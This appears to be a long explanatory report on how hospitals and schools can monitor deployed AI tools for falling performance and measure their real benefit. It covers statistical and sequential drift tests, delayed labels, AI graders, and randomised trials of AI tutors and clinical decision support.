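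The choice of measure also matters, because some measures change with the mix of cases even when the system stays the same. Take a tool that detects 90 per cent of pneumonias and correctly clears 90 per cent of other patients. When 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia, 32 per cent of its alerts are right. When 20 per cent have it, 69 per cent are right, though the tool has not improved. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which concerns models that predict whether borrowers will repay, notes that measures of how well a model ranks people by risk can also change with the mix of cases.

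Performance can also collapse while the inputs look the same, because concept drift can occur without changing them. A monitor therefore needs to check the tool's answers even when the inputs have not triggered an alarm.

### Testing for a fall in performance

Dolin and colleagues say that current monitoring of medical AI is mostly manual, sporadic and reactive, so clinicians may notice a decline only after it has done significant harm. They propose turning each check into a statistical test with known error rates.

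The hospital begins by stating a hypothesis that the data could refute. Let M₀ be the tool's accuracy at launch, M₁ its accuracy now, and τ (tau) the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. The test then compares two hypotheses:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The hospital rejects H₀, the hypothesis that performance is acceptable, only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A simpler version of the test compares M₁ with a fixed minimum, such as the accuracy the hospital required when it bought the tool.

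Before looking at any data, the hospital also sets the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when H₀ is true. A common choice is 5 per cent. The hospital should set the test's power too, which is the probability of an alarm if performance has fallen by a given amount. For the same number of cases, a lower false-alarm rate means lower power.

Next the hospital chooses which images an expert will label with the right answer. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Labelling the images about which the tool is least certain finds errors faster but distorts the estimate. Suppose the tool is uncertain about a tenth of images and wrong on 30 per cent of those, while its overall error rate is 10 per cent. If half of the labelled images come from the uncertain tenth, the raw error rate in the sample will be about 19 per cent. The hospital can correct for this by weighting each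 image according to its chance of selection. Dolin and colleagues cite methods that choose informative cases while keeping the test valid, but they regard the problem of testing with few labels as largely unsolved.

If the hospital requires 90 per cent accuracy and labels 670 random images, it should raise an alarm when the tool is right on about 590 or fewer. For measures without a convenient formula, Dolin and colleagues describe a permutation test. The hospital pools the old and new cases, splits them at random into two groups a thousand times, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the old and new cases did. If that happens less than 5 per cent of the time, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

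Finally, the hospital reports the margin τ along with the result, because a statistically significant fall can be too small to matter. With 100,000 labelled images and no margin, a fall of 0.3 percentage points would usually set off the alarm, though it might make no difference to patients. With 100 labelled images, the test would detect a fall from 90 to 87 per cent only about a quarter of the time, so the lack of an alarm would be weak evidence that the system had not got worse.

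Dolin and colleagues add a test to catch declines that an overall average hides. It compares patients' characteristics together with whether the tool was right about them, so it can detect, for example, errors shifting from young patients to old ones while the total stays the same.

The proposal is a position paper and does not report a hospital trial. It also assumes that cases within each period are independent, which is often untrue of hospital data. If images arrive in batches of ten from the same scanner and errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the hospital needs 1.9 times as many images for the same statistical power. Still, testing a fixed version leaves a record that an auditor can reproduce. Dolin and colleagues also consider systems that retrain themselves continuously, but these are hard to audit and may become less accurate without anyone noticing.

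### How many cases a test needs

For a test against a fixed minimum, a standard formula gives the number of labelled cases:

n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the required accuracy and p₁ is the lower accuracy that the hospital wants to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and z₂ is 0.842 for a power of 80 per cent. To detect a fall from 90 to 87 per cent, the hospital needs

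n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.336) / 0.03]² ≈ 670

Labelling these images would take a radiologist about 56 hours at five minutes each. Detecting a smaller change takes many more cases, about 5,700 for a fall to 89 per cent. The hospital also needs more cases, about 1,590, if it accepts any accuracy down to 89 per cent and still wants to detect a fall to 87. If it has to estimate the original accuracy from an earlier sample, it needs about 1,400 cases from each period.

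A decline in performance is even harder to detect for a small group. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of patients, the hospital needs about 13,400 images to get 670 from that minority, which takes nearly nine months at 50 images a day. The hospital can reduce the work by labelling only the minority's images, but it still has to wait for enough of those patients to arrive.

These figures are for overall accuracy. To detect the same fall in the share of pneumonias the tool finds, the hospital needs 670 patients who have pneumonia. If one patient in ten has it, that means 6,700 images, or 134,000 to detect the fall among the minority. Many hospitals could never test this on their own and would have to pool their data.

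### Why frequent checks mislead, and how sequential tests help

A hospital that tests an AI tool once a year at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm that year. If it runs the same test every week on new, independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent, even if the tool never gets worse. The hospital should expect two or three false alarms a year, and its staff may learn to ignore alarms. Testing many groups at once also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent groups, a single round of tests produces at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time.

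Retesting all the data collected so far each week, instead of only the new week's data, slows the increase in the chance of a false alarm but does not stop it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. They lose their guarantee when someone keeps checking the data and stops as soon as the result seems interesting.

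One solution is to divide the 5 per cent among the checks. With 52 weekly checks, each would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent but would need about 1,640 labelled images instead of 670. If the hospital doesn't know how many checks it will run, it can give half of the 5 per cent to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) examined similar schedules for AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The schedules kept total error within its limit, whereas a 5 per cent error rate at every check made at least one failure almost certain in the long run.

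Sequential tests need no fixed schedule, because they update the evidence after every case and remain valid whenever the hospital checks it. A simple one works like a bet against the claim that the tool is still 90 per cent accurate. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each labelled image, it multiplies the stake by 0.13/0.10 = 1.3 if the tool was wrong, and by 0.87/0.90 = 0.967 if it was right. Each factor is the probability of that result at 87 per cent accuracy divided by its probability at 90 per cent.

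If accuracy really is 90 per cent, the bet is fair, because the average factor is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 0.967 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet starting at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the stake every day for years and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

With this method, larger problems take less time to detect. If accuracy is 87 per cent from the start, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 680 images on average, about as many as the one-off test needs. If accuracy is 80 per cent, it takes only about 120. A hospital with a fixed schedule would collect 670 images in either case.

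However, this simple bet is slow to detect a decline after a long good run. After 1,000 images at 90 per cent accuracy, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.01. If the tool then falls to 87 per cent, the stake takes about 900 more images to get back to 1. One fix is to restart the bet regularly, as *Which Loans, Not How Many* does for credit models. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a much older method from factory quality control, resets the evidence whenever it falls below its starting point. With these restarts, the hospital can no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, so it has to control how often false alarms occur instead.

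Many sequential tests assume exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Hospital data often violate this assumption, since flu arrives in waves and weekend staff may take worse images. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a monitor based on such a test to correct forecasting models on five real data streams. The false-alarm guarantee failed, and they traced the failure to the data rather than to how they had built the test. The monitor was also changing the model whose errors it tracked. Han and Qu recommend control runs that measure how often a monitor raises an alarm when there is nothing to detect. A hospital could do this with records from a period when it knows the tool worked well.

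*WATCH* (2025) develops sequential tests for deployed AI that can adapt to some changes in the data, which should reduce alarms about harmless drift. Such methods are promising, but Han and Qu's result is a good reason for a hospital to test them on its own data before relying on their guarantees.

### When the right answer comes late or never

All these tests need ground truth, which may take months to arrive and may be available for only some patients. If the X-ray tool marks an image as suspicious, the patient probably gets a scan that shows whether the tool was right. If it marks the image as clear, the patient may go home, and the hospital may never learn of a mistake. The hospital then sees most of the false alarms but few of the missed cases.

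Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, trained a model on a survey of mental health among technology workers to predict who had sought treatment. They then simulated a population in which people whose mental health interfered with their work gradually became less likely to seek treatment. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 78 per cent to below 70 per cent.

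In a simulation, an alarm was set to fire if precision dropped by more than five percentage points. With immediate labels, it fired at the sixth of 20 steps, about ten days into the drift. With labels a week late, it fired at the tenth step. With labels a month late, it had not fired by the end of the simulation.

The last result is less bad than it sounds, because the simulation covered only about five weeks and a month's delay left almost no time for an alarm. If the simulation had continued, the alarm would have fired about a month late. That delay is still serious, because at the simulated rate of 300 people a day, the model would have made about 9,000 more predictions in the meantime.

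Lafrance and colleagues also ran monitors that use only the data, without labels. None gave a reliable warning. One raised repeated alarms, but these began before precision fell. The failure was predictable because the simulation changed only how people's answers related to treatment, not the answers themselves. Such monitors might still detect other kinds of drift.

When labels are late, a hospital can use a surrogate, an earlier measurement that tends to agree with the real outcome. Dolin and colleagues mention laboratory results, billing codes, and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Like any leading signal, a surrogate can stop agreeing with the outcome. If a hospital changes its billing rules, a monitor based on billing codes may report a decline even though the system's performance hasn't changed.

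Another approach is to look for weak points before deployment. Lafrance and colleagues weakened the links between treatment and the five survey answers that mattered most to the model. Precision fell below 70 per cent for only one of these answers, whether mental health interfered with work, and it did so when the link had weakened by roughly a third (95 per cent interval 21 to 44 per cent). An organisation could then watch that relationship most closely. The estimate depends on a simplified model of how the answers cause one another, and Lafrance and colleagues advise treating it as an order of magnitude.

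### When successful alerts look like mistakes

Sometimes the outcomes needed to check a system's predictions are available on time, but the system has already changed them. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment saves half of the 40. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so only 20 alerts look correct, and the tool's precision appears to be 20 per cent when it is really 40 per cent.

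The error can even make improvement look like decline, or the reverse. If a better drug saves 30 of the 40 patients, apparent precision falls to 10 per cent, and a monitor may report that the tool is failing when patients are doing better. If overworked staff stop responding to alerts, the tool no longer helps anyone and all 40 patients deteriorate, but apparent precision rises to 40 per cent and the monitor would record an improvement.

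Retraining can build the mistake into the tool. Dolin and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Extra care keeps high-risk patients from returning, so a model retrained on the new records learns that such patients have a low risk. If the hospital relies on the updated model, it may withdraw the extra care. Researchers call a prediction's effect on its own outcome "performativity", and *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, cites work on it in risk prediction.

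The most direct remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. The hospital can then measure how often the tool is right when nobody acts on its alerts, but some of the patients whose alerts are withheld will be harmed. To estimate a precision of 40 per cent to within ten percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 92 alerts. About 37 of those patients would deteriorate, and treatment would have saved about 18 of them.

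Withholding alerts is hard to justify once doctors have good evidence that acting on them helps. It is easier to defend while the benefit is uncertain, which is also the usual condition for a randomised trial. A hospital can reduce the harm by withholding only alerts near the threshold, where treatment is least likely to matter, though the result then applies only to borderline patients. It can also run the tool before launch without showing doctors the alerts, so that patients receive their usual care. This gives a baseline unaffected by the alerts but cannot reveal a decline that comes years later.

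Causal models estimate what would have happened without treatment. A hospital might compare treated patients with similar ones whom doctors did not treat despite an alert. The hospital doesn't have to withhold treatment from anyone, but the estimate is reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes. Doctors may leave a patient untreated because the patient looks well, a reason the records don't contain. The untreated group will then be healthier than the treated one, and the tool will seem to raise more false alarms than it does. The hospital might then switch off a working tool, which could harm later patients. The method also needs more detailed records about patients and staff, which makes monitoring more intrusive.

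Some tools can be checked more easily, by having experts judge from the notes and test results available at the time of the alert whether the patient was already ill. Later treatment cannot affect that judgment. This method works for a tool that detects an existing infection, but not for one that predicts an illness that has not begun.

### What changes with language models

Dolin and colleagues limit their framework to models that predict or classify. A language model can give many good answers to the same question, so a monitor often can't check its replies against a single right answer, and somebody has to judge each reply by written criteria instead.

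Experts are slow to rate answers, and they disagree. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* reports that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30 to 40 per cent or more. If one physician rates the March answers and another rates the April answers, a difference of a few points may reflect only the change of rater. It is safer to give each rater a mixture of old and new answers without saying which is which.

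Many developers now use a second AI system to grade conversations, and it can score far more of them than people can. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* notes that such graders tend to favour long answers and answers from models like themselves. An update that makes a chatbot wordier and slightly less accurate could therefore raise its scores. The paper recommends using a grader from a different model family and checking its scores against clinicians' judgements. Its authors work mostly at Google, which makes such systems, and they present no new measurements of how well these steps work.

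The grader can change as well. Suppose 4 per cent of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, and the grader flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag 8.4 per cent of all answers. If an update to the grader cuts the share of safe answers it flags to 3 per cent, the total drops to about 6.5 per cent, although the chatbot is no safer. The monitor can catch this by keeping a fixed set of old answers and rescoring them with each new version of the grader.

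A provider may update the underlying model without telling deployers. Deployers can watch for this by sending the same set of questions every day, several times each to allow for random variation. If the answers change, the model or its settings have probably changed. If the answers stay the same while scores in real use fall, the more likely cause is a change in what users ask, since users adapt their questions as they gain experience with a system.

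After an update, the old baseline may no longer apply. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* tested this by replacing a language model with a smaller one in a system designed to keep its miss rate below 10 per cent. The miss rate was 9.9 per cent when the researchers set the new model's threshold from fresh data, and 16.4 per cent when they reused the old model's scores. A deployer who doesn't know about an update has no reason to recalibrate, so the system's miss rate may exceed its intended limit.

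### How many hospitals check their tools

Most US hospitals say they check at least some of their AI tools, but fewer say they check most of them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2024, in which 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose predictive models run outside the record system, and it reports somewhat lower figures.

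| Check in 2024 | At least some models (Chang and colleagues) | All or most models (Chang and colleagues) | Most or all models (Everson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 66% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 53% |
| Monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | 53% |

More hospitals are checking their models. In 2023, only 63 per cent checked all or most of them for accuracy, and 44 per cent for bias. But Everson and colleagues found that about a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks on most of their models. Of these hospitals, 28 per cent were already using generative AI, which is harder to check.

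The figures probably overstate hospitals' monitoring. About half of those invited responded, and although both analyses weight the answers to represent all hospitals, weighting cannot correct for every difference between those that replied and those that didn't. The hospitals also reported on themselves, and in the analysis by Chang and colleagues, 18 per cent did not know whether anyone monitored their models after installation. The published results don't show how many cases a hospital examined or how often, so a hospital that looked at twenty patients once a year could count as monitoring.

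How well a hospital monitors its AI models depends partly on its resources. A study in *Health Affairs* found that hospitals with high operating margins, those in larger systems and those that built their own models were more likely to check for accuracy and bias, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. Small hospitals also have fewer patients to test with. A hospital taking ten X-rays a day would need almost four years to collect the 13,400 images required to check a model on a minority group that makes up 5 per cent of patients.

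Hospitals cannot count on manufacturers to monitor AI tools after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, included a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

The task of monitoring AI in US hospitals is growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. The study covers only adoption, so the latest national figures on hospitals' local checks date from 2024 and concern predictive models.

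## How can benefit be measured?

To measure the benefit of an AI system, an organisation has to compare people's outcomes with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system. Organisations often measure something easier instead, such as how many people use the system, how much they like it or how often it is right. A hospital, for example, can keep a tool at 90 per cent accuracy for years without learning whether any patient is better off because of it.

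### Why usage, satisfaction and accuracy do not show benefit

Heavy users of a tool may do well for reasons unrelated to it. In 2025–26 a school district in Arizona gave 6,000 middle-school pupils access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. But Barshay (2026) points out in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the pupils who practised more may have been more motivated, and might have scored higher anyway.

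Suppose that keen pupils would score 60 points without a tutor and the rest 50, and that the tutor adds 2 points for anyone who uses it. If only the keen pupils use it, they score 62 and the others 50. The gap has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the tool on its users + lead the users would have had anyway

12 = 2 + 10

More use of an AI system doesn't guarantee more benefit. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials in which primary-school pupils used an AI reading platform either alone or with an adult who encouraged them. The adults raised use by one to four minutes a week, but the pupils' achievement did not improve.

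Satisfaction is an unreliable measure of benefit because people often misjudge what a tool has done for them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then all took a test without it. Those who had studied with AI scored 0.27 SD higher but did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so a satisfaction survey could have missed the benefit.

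A system's accuracy is not enough to show that it benefits people. An accurate warning is useless if the nurses have already identified the patient as at risk. The quality of work produced with a tool can also mislead. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which some students, chosen at random, got an AI chatbot earlier than the rest. While only they had it, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 69.95 points and the others averaged 71.52, a difference that could be due to chance.

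Developers' own documents rarely provide information about benefit. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ethics guidelines with model cards, the documents in which developers describe their AI models. It found four themes across this material, including beneficence, but developers wrote mostly about what their models can do and how reliable they are.

### Designs that supply the missing comparison

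Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a tool, so every measurement of benefit needs an estimate of the outcome that wasn't observed. Random assignment is the most dependable way to get one because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, such as motivation.

| Design | Source of the comparison | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | People or groups that a draw left without the tool | Many people go without during the trial, and researchers must collect outcomes from them too | The comparison group may use similar tools |
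| Staged roll-out | Sites still waiting for the tool | Late sites wait | Other changes during the roll-out can distort the result |
| Interrupted time series | The same site's trend before launch | Nobody goes without, but the site needs long records | Something else may have changed at launch |
| Small group kept without the tool | A few per cent of users, chosen by a draw | These users miss any benefit for as long as the comparison lasts | A small group gives an imprecise estimate |

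A staged roll-out suits an organisation that cannot start everywhere at once. A hospital group with 12 wards might switch on a tool in three wards each quarter and draw lots for the order, so the average ward would wait four and a half months. In education, however, a delay can mean that some students never get the tool during their course. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, drew lots for which classes would get AI tools at once and which would get them a term later. A student who took a one-term course in the control group would have finished it before the tools arrived.

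An interrupted time series projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the actual results differ from it. Suppose that 8 per cent of patients deteriorate unnoticed in the month before launch, after two years in which this share fell by 0.1 percentage points a month. A year later it is 6.5 per cent. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the tool would appear to have reduced the share by 1.5 points. But the share would have fallen to 6.8 per cent if the earlier trend had continued, so at most 0.3 points can be due to the tool. Even that difference could be due to extra night staff who started in the same month as the launch. Records from a similar hospital without the tool would help to rule that out.

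Withholding a tool from a small group to measure its benefit works best for services with many users. A provider with 100,000 users that withholds the tool from 5 per cent of them can measure its average effect to within about 0.03 standard deviations (SD). A school of 1,000 pupils that withholds it from 50 can measure the effect only to within about 0.28 SD, which is too imprecise to detect most of the effects that studies of AI tutors have found.

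Researchers can also let everyone use a tool and randomise only who receives advice on how to use it. In an experiment at a Chilean university, described in J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, some students received e-mails urging them to use a course chatbot as a tutor before their final exam, for example by asking it for practice questions. Their exam results rose by 0.22 standard deviations. Earlier e-mails that only encouraged students to use the chatbot had not improved their midterm results. This design withholds only the advice, but it therefore measures the benefit of the advice, not of the chatbot itself.

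Random assignment makes a comparison fair only if researchers can measure nearly everyone assigned. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a randomised study of an AI tutor for school science in England, 929 pupils took the first test but 644 took the last. The tutor's estimated effect was 0.33 standard deviations, but 33 per cent of the control group had dropped out, compared with 28 per cent of the group with the tutor. If different kinds of pupil dropped out of each group, the estimate partly reflects who stayed.

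### When withholding a tool is fair

As with alerts, withholding a tool from some people is fairest while nobody knows whether it works, because those who receive it may end up worse off. An organisation that gives it to everyone at once exposes more people to the same risk and learns less.

Scarcity is another good reason to assign access at random. If a school has tablets for only half of its classes, a lottery deprives nobody of something they could otherwise have had, and is fairer than giving the tablets to whichever teachers ask first. The comparison group should still receive the usual care or teaching, and someone independent should review the plan. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that a national ethics committee approved the trial in Sierra Leone, and that teachers, parents and pupils consented to it, before it began.

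How long it is fair to withhold a tool also depends on the stakes. A company may reasonably leave a few users without a writing assistant for a year, but a hospital could not withhold an alarm for that long if trials had shown that it saves lives. The hospital could still study the alarm with a time series or by comparing two versions of it. Any comparison that withholds a tool should therefore have an end date and a rule for stopping early. Rotating the people who go without the tool would spread the burden but make long-term effects impossible to measure.

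### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching. Google and Fab AI, an organisation that works on AI in education, ran the trial in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low studied remedial maths in Tennessee (*One Click Away*, 2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied AI tutoring at their own institution, the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, 2026).

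| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini | Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | A study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils below grade level in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Assigned by lot | 48 classrooms | 53 year groups within schools | 30 instructors |
| Duration | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
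| Comparison | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Effect on achievement | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD within the same course, −0.29 SD overall |
| Actual use | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | The median pupil wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |

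In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers planned each lesson, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The estimated gain in test scores would move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. The trial compared a package of tablets, pair work and AI with ordinary lessons, so it can't isolate the effect of the AI.

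Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations (SD). That benchmark comes from low- and middle-income countries. In Arizona, the organisation that commissioned the Goblins study equated 0.11 SD with three months of learning, but the Sierra Leone conversion would make it six to nine months. Comparisons between trials should therefore use standard deviations, although these also depend on how varied the pupils are.

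The Tennessee trial used daily sessions for pupils who had fallen behind. Its gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Pupils wrote to Khanmigo in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 per cent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Structured practice could therefore explain the whole benefit. The programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, so even a small gain may be worth having.

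Oreopoulos and Low also kept every pupil with available test scores in the analysis after the first term of remedial maths, including those who had left the sessions. Pupils leave once their scores improve, so any school that monitors only those who stay could miss the pupils whom the tutor helped most.

Both trials also produced a larger figure for pupils who participated fully. In Tennessee it was 0.14 SD for a full year of participation, and Khan Academy's founder wants to "anchor" on that number (Khan, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). In Sierra Leone it was 0.38 SD for pupils who reached 12 hours. That is roughly the overall gain divided by the 69 per cent of pupils who got there, which assumes that pupils with fewer hours gained nothing. The trial's estimate of 0.016 SD per hour would give only 0.19 SD for 12 hours. A school deciding whether to offer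 a tutor to everyone should use the average for everyone offered it, because some of its pupils will also hardly use it.

The Maryland result is the hardest to explain. In the classes with the assistant, grades fell by 0.29 SD and recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 SD. But *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only about 15 per cent of the students with access used the assistant. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) argues that so little use could hardly have had so large an effect. For these students to account for the entire fall in grades, their own grades would have had to drop by about 1.9 SD on average, and many of them used the assistant only once.

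The assistant may have changed how instructors taught, or the difference may reflect the instructors themselves, since each group had only 15 and course grades depend partly on who awards them. Bartanen adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, but it gave the university good reason for its decision to postpone a wider release.

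In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported a benefit in a similar setting. In a trial with 7,200 students, they helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.59), while course satisfaction did not change detectably. Li and colleagues think their results differed from earlier negative ones because of the instructors' role. But the trial did not test that explanation, because no class received a centrally designed tool.

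These results show why benefit must be measured where a system is used. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* pools 14 other studies and finds an average gain of 0.19 SD, which would have led Maryland to expect an improvement. The trials differ in their tutors, teachers, tests and comparison groups, and nobody yet knows which difference matters most. A school too small to run its own trial could join a shared one, or at least check whether its pupils use the tutor and what they would be doing otherwise.

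### Fewer errors and better health

In health care, researchers have tested one tool's effect on both clinicians' decisions and patients' health. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where a language model called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an early version that gave advice only on request. Its successor reads the notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians decide whether to follow it.

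OpenAI and Penda published the first large study in July 2025, covering nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. According to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. These figures measure the quality of decisions, but better decisions do not always change patients' outcomes. Many people with a cold, for example, recover even if the clinician prescribes the wrong treatment.

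A later trial took patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Mateen, Denniston, Riley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors in Kenyan primary care, to use the record system with or without AI. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0 per cent of those whose officers did not, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to the medical news site ReachMD.

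Reviewers who did not know which officers had the AI judged that those with it wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans, according to the clinical reference service epocrates. Antibiotic-related costs were also lower. Penda can therefore claim that its clinicians make better decisions with the tool, but it cannot yet claim that its patients recover better.

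The trial does not rule out a benefit to patients. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could, by a simple calculation, lie between 0.4 percentage points fewer failures and 0.8 points more. Allowing for similarities among patients seen by the same officer would widen that range. A trial would need roughly 55,000 patients to reliably detect a 16 per cent relative fall from a failure rate of 2 per cent.

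Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart, and she found signs of a congenital defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. If he had gone home with the defect undetected, the harm might have appeared only months later, after the trial's fourteen days had ended. But a single case cannot establish an overall benefit, because the tool may have misled someone else. The researchers acknowledge in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the effect could also differ in richer countries, where care is already better.

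### Weighing right alerts against wrong ones

For a tool that predicts illness, a hospital can estimate whether the alerts are worth acting on before it runs a trial. The usual measure is called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which one would act. A true positive is an alert for someone who has or will have the illness, and a false positive is an alert for someone who does not. A doctor who would treat anyone with a risk of at least 10 per cent accepts nine needless treatments for each patient who needs treatment. A false positive therefore counts one ninth (0.10/0.90) as much as a true positive.

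Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have the illness, and the tool flags 60 of them along with 200 healthy patients. The net benefit is 0.060 − 0.200 × 1/9 = 0.038, which is equivalent to finding 38 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The table compares this with other policies. The figures for doctors without the tool are invented for the example.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at p = 10% |
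|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the tool's alerts | 60 | 200 | 0.038 |
| Treat everyone | 80 | 920 | −0.022 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors' judgement without the tool | 58 | 180 | 0.038 |

Using the tool gives better results than treating everyone or treating nobody, but no better than what these doctors already do. An evaluation without the last row would make the tool look useful.

The result also depends on p, and people may disagree about what p should be. With the same alerts, the tool is better than treating everyone only if p is above about 3 per cent, and better than treating nobody only if p is below about 23 per cent. A low p suits a cheap, harmless treatment, and a high p suits a risky operation. Two patients with the same illness may also feel differently about side effects, but the formula uses the same p for both.

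Net benefit assumes that staff act on the alerts and that treatment helps the patients who need it, so it does not measure whether anybody's health improves. If the treatment doesn't work, a tool with a net benefit of 0.038 does no good. The formula also leaves out the price of the software and the time that staff spend on it.

Net benefit is an average, so it can hide a group for whom the tool does more harm than good. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority, and that the tool correctly flags 2 of them and wrongly flags 30. Their net benefit is −0.013, but that of the other 900 is 0.043, so the overall figure is still 0.038.

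### Who benefits, and for how long

In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained most. If the trend is a straight line, pupils one standard deviation (SD) below the average gained only about 0.06 SD, while those one SD above it gained about 0.45 SD. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that new classroom technology often widens such gaps. In Maryland, Liu and colleagues estimate that the loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups of pupils, but their estimates could rule out only large differences.

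Most trials end too early to show whether a benefit lasts. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains in their experiment were still there a week later. The Sierra Leone trial lasted eight weeks. Teachers there described pupils rushing to class for more time with Gemini, and some of that enthusiasm may wear off. Benefits can also grow, as they did in Tennessee in the second year, when pupils practised more.

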